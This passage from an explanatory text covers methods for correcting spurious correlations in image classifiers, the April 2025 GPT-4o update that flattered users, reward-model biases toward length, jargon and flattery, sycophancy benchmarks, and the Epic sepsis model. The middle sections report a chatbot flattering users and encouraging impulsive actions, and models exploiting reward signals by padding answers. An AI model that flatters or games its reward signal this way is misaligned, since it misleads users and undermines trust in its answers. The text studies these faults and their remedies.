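Just Train Twice still needs some group labels. The developer must choose when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the images it got wrong. Liu and colleagues made these choices by measuring worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set (images held back for comparing settings). When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the test images fell to 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the method still reached 86.9% with a validation set of only 119 images, but with half as many it reached only 76.0%.

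### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrain even less of the network in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, assumes that ordinary training has already taught the network to detect the bird as well as the background. The fault then lies in the last layer, which combines these features into a score:

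score = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b

Suppose a network classifies birds using two features. Shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. If the weights are 1 for shape and 3 for background, a duck on land has a score of 1 − 3 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. If retraining changes the weights to 2 and 0.2, the score becomes 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the classification is correct.

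The developer trains a new last layer on a dataset with equal numbers of images from each group, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The background doesn't predict the label in this dataset, so giving it a large weight does little to reduce the training error. Kirichenko and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, about the same as Group DRO, with a small fraction of the computation.

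The smallest group limits the size of the balanced dataset. With only 56 images of waterbirds on land, the four groups together can contain at most 224 images. The images should also be new to the network, because it makes few errors on images it has memorised, which leaves the last layer little to learn from.

### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of the same name. It requires data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and a record of which environment each example came from, but the developer does not have to name the cue. The method assumes that the cue's link with the label varies between environments, while the true feature's link stays the same.

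Their main demonstration uses handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but the researchers deliberately made it wrong for a random quarter of the images. They then coloured each digit red or green:

| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 90% | 80% | 10% |

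If the training environments are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, so ordinary training favours colour over shape. The resulting network was 17.1% accurate in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation reached 66.9%, and the highest accuracy possible from shape alone is 75%.

The method divides a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w, which turns them into an answer. If Lₑ is the loss in environment e, the objective is

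minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment

A representation based on colour does not meet this condition, because no single classifier is best in both environments. When colour is right 90% of the time, the best classifier assigns its answer log odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. When colour is right 80% of the time, the best value is 1.4. For shape, the best value is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1, in both environments.

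This condition is hard to enforce directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They treat Φ(x) as the model's score and w as a number that multiplies it:

minimise Σₑ [Lₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Lₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero when slightly raising or lowering the model's confidence would not reduce the loss in that environment. A large λ therefore favours scores that are equally well calibrated in every environment.

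For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a representation that meets the original condition in enough sufficiently different training environments will also meet it in new ones, if the true relationship stays the same. It is hard to know how many environments are enough.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear setting, the method needs more training environments than there are accidental features. Otherwise, a model can meet the method's invariance condition while still relying on accidental features, and can have a lower loss than a model that uses only the true features.

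An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose colour is right 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, a watermark is right 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second, and their errors are independent. A model that weights the two cues equally behaves identically in both environments. The cues agree in 74% of cases and are then right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the model guesses at random. Its overall accuracy is 85%, better than the 75% from shape, and nothing in invariant risk minimisation rules it out. If both cues were right only 10% of the time in a new environment, its accuracy would fall to 10%.

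A third training environment in which both cues were right 70% of the time would reveal this model's reliance on the cues, because agreement between them would be less reliable there. But a developer who does not know how many cues exist cannot know how many hospitals to include. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that non-linear models can come close to meeting the condition in training and still fail on data that differ enough from the training data.

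*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by two of the method's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared many training methods under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training often did as well as methods designed for new environments. Delzer and Bender cite several later benchmarks that also produced mixed results. These findings give good reason to distrust gains measured against a poorly tuned baseline. They do not contradict the Waterbirds results, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured overall accuracy in a new environment, while the main benefit on Waterbirds was in small groups that the developers had already identified.

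### Correcting a model with only a few exceptions

The early experiments also made correction easier by letting developers choose their settings on validation data with plenty of examples that contradicted the cue. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender made such examples scarce in both the training and validation data, as they often are in medicine.

They used five image collections, and made two variants of all but the last:

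- Squares: artificial images in which the model judges the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: photographs of celebrities with an added watermark, which is usually bolder on smiling faces.
- Blond: photographs of celebrities in which gender is a cue for hair colour.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, in which the colour cast reveals the hospital.
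- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of development, in which size is a cue for the stage.

In the symmetric variants, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images, leaving two rare groups. In the asymmetric variants, the cue was evenly split in one class, leaving only one rare group. Each of these eight variants had 800 training and 200 validation images, including eight training and two validation images in each rare group. The follicle images were less skewed, and the researchers used them as they were.

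For the symmetric Smiling variant, the uncorrected model had a validation accuracy of 94.0% but a worst-group accuracy of 7.3% on the test images. A developer who looked only at validation accuracy would have had no reason to correct the model.

### Five corrections compared

Delzer and Bender applied Deep Feature Reweighting, Group DRO and three newer methods to the same finished models. Two of the newer methods use a concept vector v, the direction in the network's activations that represents the cue:

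- P-ClArC replaces each image's position along v with the average position of images without the cue. If the second of two activations represents the cue and its average without the cue is 1, then (3, 5) becomes (3, 1).
- RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to the cue, λ · (∇ₕ score(h) · v)², where h is the vector of activations.

The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images:

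1. An image generator makes small changes to a training image until the model changes its answer.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the correct answer has changed too.
3. If it has not, the developer adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the model on the enlarged dataset.

For example, if making the watermark bolder changes the model's answer to "smiling" but the person is still not smiling, the edited photograph becomes a new example that contradicts the cue.

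With the true group labels, the corrected models had these worst-group accuracies. CFKD does not use group labels.

| Variant | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
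| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

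Most corrections helped, but few corrected models reached the accuracies that made the older methods well known. On the symmetric Smiling variant, even the best method misclassified almost half of the group it handled worst.

The comparison put the two older methods at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, against the advice of Kirichenko and colleagues. Most variants had only 32 such images, and the network usually classified them all correctly before the correction began, so retraining changed very little. On the follicle images, where the network still misclassified 18% of the 372 images available for retraining, Deep Feature Reweighting achieved the best worst-group accuracy of any method.

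Group DRO had a similar problem, because the researchers applied it to finished models instead of training new ones. The study shows how these methods perform as late repairs with little data, so it does not refute the results on Waterbirds.

### Group labels found automatically

Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiments without the true group labels. They used SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps, to infer which images contained the cue. For four of the nine variants, including both Blond ones, it produced no usable labels. These are the averages over the other five:

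| Method | Mean accuracy of the groups, true labels | Mean accuracy of the groups, SpRAy labels | Worst-group accuracy, true labels | Worst-group accuracy, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 63.7% | 63.7% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 69.6% | 65.7% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
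| CFKD | 85.0% | 85.0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

The inferred labels reduced the average benefit of every method that used them, but all the averages remained above those of the uncorrected models. These averages leave out the variants in which the search for labels failed completely.

Producing the labels also took manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heatmap data in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their results.

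In the Blond photographs, SpRAy tended to sort faces by background colour instead of gender. In one Camelyon17 variant, it picked out images partly covered by a black bar, all in the same class. These may have been further spurious correlations, which the researchers had not planned and could not evaluate without labels.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

The shortage of exceptions also made it hard to choose settings. With two images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that guesses has a one in four chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% on this group is 99.7%.

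This was a particular problem for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to choose. With SpRAy labels on the symmetric Smiling variant, RR-ClArC produced a model about as good as its best one with true labels. But that model ranked only twelfth on the validation images, and the one that ranked first performed much worse on the test images. Group DRO has fewer settings, which probably helped make its results more consistent.

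### How strong is the case for CFKD?

Delzer and Bender rank the methods by mean accuracy across the four groups, and CFKD came first by that measure in six of the nine variants. It came first on worst-group accuracy in only four. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 63.4% over all nine variants, compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 variant, CFKD slightly lowered worst-group accuracy.

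Bender co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and both researchers worked on a 2025 paper about it. Their evaluation of the method is therefore not independent, though others can check the results using their published code.

The teacher also gave CFKD an advantage. Instead of a human expert, the researchers used a model they had trained on a balanced version of each dataset. This teacher had learned from many rare-group examples that the other methods did not have. For smiles and hair colour, it is a reasonable substitute for a person, who could easily judge the edited photographs. It is less clear how well a pathologist could judge artificially altered tissue. Delzer and Bender could not tell whether poor edits caused the failure on Camelyon17, because they lacked the expertise to assess the edits.

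### A benchmark on medical images

Müller and Berens (2026) separately tested correction in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They had far more data than Delzer and Bender and recorded the cue for every image. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial imaging flaw as the cue. A third used handwritten digits. In each training set, the cue matched the label 95% of the time.

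The simplest correction was rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups until the cue no longer predicts the label. The other methods try to keep the cue out of the features used for diagnosis. Most of them split the network's internal summary of an image into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the cue, and penalise any statistical dependence D between them:

loss = ½ (disease loss + cue loss) + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

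One version measures the dependence between the two parts by distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. Another trains a second network to estimate their mutual information. Adversarial training uses a single summary and rewards the network for making the cue impossible to predict from that summary.

Müller and Berens tested the models on the original test images and on a reversed set, in which 95% of the images had combinations of cue and label that were rare in training. The AUCs were:

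| Method | X-rays, original | X-rays, reversed | Retina, original | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

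On the reversed X-rays, the ordinary model did slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing achieved nearly all of the possible improvement and trailed the two best methods by less than the variation between training runs. On the retinal images, combining rebalancing with distance correlation had a clearer advantage.

The models also differed in how much information about the cue they retained. On a balanced set of X-rays, Müller and Berens tried to predict the patient's sex from the part of the summary meant for the disease. They succeeded 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, while guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The rebalanced model still contained some information about the patient's sex, even though it no longer depended on it heavily. Further training on unbalanced data might lead the model to use this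 information again.

The benefit of correction depended on how often the cue matched the label. For the digits, correction made little difference until the match exceeded 85%, but on the X-rays several methods helped when it was between 70% and 85%. A developer whose data contains a weaker cue may therefore gain little from correction, and some methods could do harm. One version of the split network, which used a different measure of dependence, had a lower AUC on the original X-rays than a model trained in the ordinary way.

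### Cues that the correction leaves in place

All these methods need information about the cue. Group DRO and rebalancing get it from labels on the training data, Just Train Twice from a labelled validation set, invariant risk minimisation from differences between environments, and CFKD from a teacher. Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO can still work when the groups are imperfectly specified, but the groups must be related to the cue.

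Most methods also need examples that contradict the cue. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, Group DRO would have only two groups, and the background would give the right answer in both. CFKD can create the missing combinations, and Delzer and Bender cite an earlier experiment in which it reduced reliance on a cue that always matched the label. But CFKD depends on the teacher to recognise that the correct answer stays the same when only the cue changes.

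Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on another. Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using car pictures with two cues, the background and an object beside the car. Several methods that made models rely less on one of these cues made them rely more on the other. Müller and Berens warn that their own benchmark has a single known cue and cannot rule out this effect. The COVID-19 detectors are a realistic example of the danger, since X-rays from different sources differed in markers, borders and positioning at once.

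A developer can treat each combination of cues as a separate group, but each added yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. Ten such cues and two labels make 2,048 groups, so the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would average about two per group. Many groups would be empty, and a network could easily memorise the few images in the rest.

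## Checks before release: the ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Most corrective training works only if the developer already knows the cue. Developers can also run a broad set of checks before releasing a model to look for faults of any kind. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The results looked good, but the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

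Researchers call a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". One suspected cause is training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. For qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as helpfulness, developers often add a stage based on preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits these choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

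P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible:

minimise −Σ ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

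The data record which answer a person chose but not why. If the better answers also tend to be longer, sound more confident or agree with the user, the reward model can fit the choices partly by rewarding these features. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes writing style, especially length, as the feature that language models most commonly exploit.

### How padding earns reward

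Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one long answer and one short one. They prefer the long answer in 800 pairs, because it usually contains more useful detail. A crude reward model that notices only length fits these choices best if it gives the longer answer a bonus b for which σ(b) = 0.8:

b = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

The language model can now earn this bonus without adding any detail. Padding a concise answer with repetition doesn't improve it but raises its score by 1.39, and the reward model predicts that 80% of people would prefer the padded version.

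Developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of training under such a limit:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · exp(r / β)

A smaller β means a looser limit. If the language model originally wrote the padded and concise versions equally often, then after training it would write the padded one four times as often with a β of 1, 16 times as often with a β of 0.5, and about a million times as often with a β of 0.1. So training can turn a tendency in the data into something the model does almost every time.

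A real reward model also scores content, so its bonus for length would normally be smaller. But it will still reward length somewhat if length helps predict people's choices beyond what the model can predict from content.

### Biases in existing reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 questions and made counterfactual pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in each pair were therefore rewrites, which reduces the risk that the reward model responds to traces of editing. The synthetic X-rays may have had this problem.

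Three people judged each pair. The four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because three people are an imperfect guide to what most people prefer. But the errors tended to favor responses that had the feature being tested. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

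Slight imbalances in the training data may have contributed to this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that would justify a bonus of only 0.18 points. Yet jargon was one of the two features on which the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

Developers also use general language models as judges, and these may pick flattering answers more often than people do. In the same study, three commercial models picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

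Newer reward models have different biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words, padded correct answers of about 480 words, and incorrect answers. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised the padded answers and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with an expression of doubt.

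### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the failed update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025 and attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May with more detail.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how ChatGPT used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations.

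Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 60:40 |
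|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Each signal still gives the two answers the same scores as before, but the new weights give the flattering one a higher reward. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish the real weights or any measurements of sycophancy, so outsiders cannot check it.

### What each check showed

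OpenAI's review before release had four main parts:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide and health | No separate result reported |
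| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

The trial was a weak check on this fault because it used one of the same measures as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to do well in a trial that counts them, just as a model that relies on the background does well on test photographs with the usual backgrounds. More users would have made the measurement more precise without showing whether the praise was deserved.

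The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The offline tests and the trial both looked good, so OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the model because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

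OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its guidelines discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had produced a test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass before release. The existing safety tests covered known dangers, and the offline tests covered known skills.

### Withdrawal and new rules

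OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the fault reached many people within days.

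OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also said it would let volunteers try updates early, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and publish the known limitations of each update.

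The rule about expert testers' impressions most directly addresses the decision to release the update, because testers can object to a fault that nobody has learned to measure. But it will also produce false alarms, and testers who dislike a harmless change of tone could delay a good update. OpenAI did not say how strong an impression must be to stop a release.

### Spurious correlation or badly chosen objective?

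Agreement with the user can serve as a cue for quality, as grass does for cows. If users are right in 90% of rated conversations, agreeing is correct 90% of the time, and a reward model that cannot check the facts will learn to reward agreement. Agreement stops indicating quality when the user is wrong, which is when an accurate answer matters most.

But users may also give an answer a thumbs-up because it flatters them. In that case, flattery causes the rating and will keep doing so after release, so the correlation between the two is stable. The mistake is using the rating to measure quality, which is more accurately described as a badly chosen objective than as a spurious correlation.

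The two faults need different remedies. A developer could correct the first by adding conversations in which the user is wrong and asking raters to check the facts. More thumbs ratings would not correct the second, which lies in the objective, because even a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reward flattery. OpenAI's accounts suggest that the objective was at least part of the problem, since the trial users seemed to like the updated model. Both faults may have been present, and the published evidence is not enough to tell them apart.

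### Correcting for length

When developers know the cue, they can adjust the score. One method estimates how much the score rises with length across a fixed set of answers, and subtracts that amount:

corrected score = r(answer) − g · length

In the padding example, subtracting 1.39 points from the longer answer's score would remove the reward for padding. But it would also penalize an answer that was longer because it contained more useful detail. Evaluators make a similar adjustment when they compare finished models. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automated judge, estimates which answer would win if both were equally long.

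Lamparth and colleagues tested what a simple length penalty does during training. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the reward

r(answer) − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

where tokens are words or pieces of words and λ was 0, 4 or 8. They ran the training four times with each value. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. With no penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the shift, at least for this combination of language model and reward model.

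The result resembles the one with the car pictures, where removing one cue made a model rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish among a successful correction, a shift to another bias, and an overcorrection that lowers quality. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained language model will write different answers.

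They recommend measuring the answers a language model writes after training with the corrected reward, and tracking features such as confidence and sycophancy as well as length. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it worked, though some may have. In its trial, OpenAI examined the finished model's own answers but did not track flattery.

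Fein and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, remove a bias inside the reward model instead. They average the model's activations for long answers and for short ones, and take the direction p from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. They then remove that component from the activations h of every new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases related to length, expressions of doubt and the order of answers, without significantly reducing accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked poorly for sycophancy, which apparently does not correspond to a single direction. An answer that agrees with the user may be flattering or simply correct, and distinguishing the two requires understanding the question.

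### Training on altered answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. The reward models then learned from further examples in which the answer with jargon lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied widely:

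| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the new examples made them choose such answers even less often.

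This measure is questionable for flattery because it treats the majority's choice as correct. A reward model that rejects flattery more consistently than people do therefore scores worse. A developer who wants honest answers might prefer the retrained model.

The method also requires a list of features to correct. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that does not. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then creates two kinds of training pair:

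- To teach the reward model what matters, it rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse. The better version wins.
- To teach the reward model what does not matter, it places two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so the pair counts as a tie.

If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

which is smallest when d is zero. A reward model that gave the longer of two irrelevant answers a higher score would therefore incur a penalty, although nobody had named length as a cue.

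With one base model, Gemma-2-9B, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, while an earlier correction called RRM reached 83.5%. On the harder chat questions, Crome scored lower than RRM, 65.8% to 69.2%. In another version of the experiment, the researchers reworded the test examples or added irrelevant text, and accuracy fell by about 20% for Crome and about 22% for RRM.

Crome doesn't need a list of cues because it relies on a language model to identify which qualities matter. But if that model classed a warm, supportive tone as one of those qualities, the new pairs could teach the reward model to favour flattery.

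*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in the reward model itself. It generated possible explanations from the scores of 50 pairs of answers, tested them on altered answers, and identified six candidate biases for use in retraining. A sample this small is likely to reveal common biases, but it could easily miss one that appears only in rare conversations.

### Measuring flattery in 2026

Developers and independent researchers now have several tests for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied three of them to three models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training:

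- SycEval measures whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The tester asks a mathematical or medical question, then disputes the answer with increasingly forceful objections, the last of which includes a citation.
- The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, describes a user's background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view.
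- ELEPHANT measures social flattery in personal advice. An automated judge decides, for example, whether an answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | After imitation training | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
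| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. This suggests that reward models are not the main source of sycophancy in general. It does not contradict OpenAI's explanation of the April update, which concerns why one version of a model was worse than the previous one. The three models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

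A model can do well on one test of sycophancy and badly on another. SmolLM3's final version had the lowest score on SycEval but matched the user's opinion 91.7% of the time. A developer who used only SycEval to approve a release could miss this.

The tests also have technical weaknesses. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval varies both the timing and the strength of the objections, so a score does not show which of them changed the model's answer. It also cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Some of these reversals may reflect unstable answers more than a tendency to please the user. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.2 on medical questions, therefore adjusts its scores for erratic changes, which consistently lowered them.

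That study found less sycophancy in larger models within the Qwen 3 family. Early work by Perez and colleagues had found the opposite, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). A developer therefore cannot assume that a larger model will be more or less sycophantic.

Some developers now publish their own results. Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. A relative figure does not show how often the new model still flatters people, and outsiders cannot easily compare the figure with another company's.

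### The next fault without a test

These tests make it less likely that another update like the one of April 2025 would pass unnoticed, but they give little protection against other habits that training happens to reward. OpenAI has since described a harmless example in which its models, beginning with GPT-5.1, developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. The habit became noticeable during testing of GPT-5.5. The company traced it to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which rewards had favoured answers containing such words. It had then spread to the models' other conversations. A test for flattery would not have detected this habit, and few developers would have thought to test for it.

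## Watching a model after release: sepsis alerts

A hospital's risk score can mislead doctors for years, whereas users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days. This is because a doctor who receives one alert usually cannot tell whether it adds new information. To find out, someone has to compare many alerts with what happened to the patients.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. The first version used logistic regression to score every patient from 0 to 100, and it updated the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chose a threshold, and a score above it triggered an alert. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using the model in hundreds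 of hospitals.

### The developer's figures and an outside test

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They used the records of about 38,500 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

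At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only 12% of these stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. The sepsis patients it found included 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, and there was about one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

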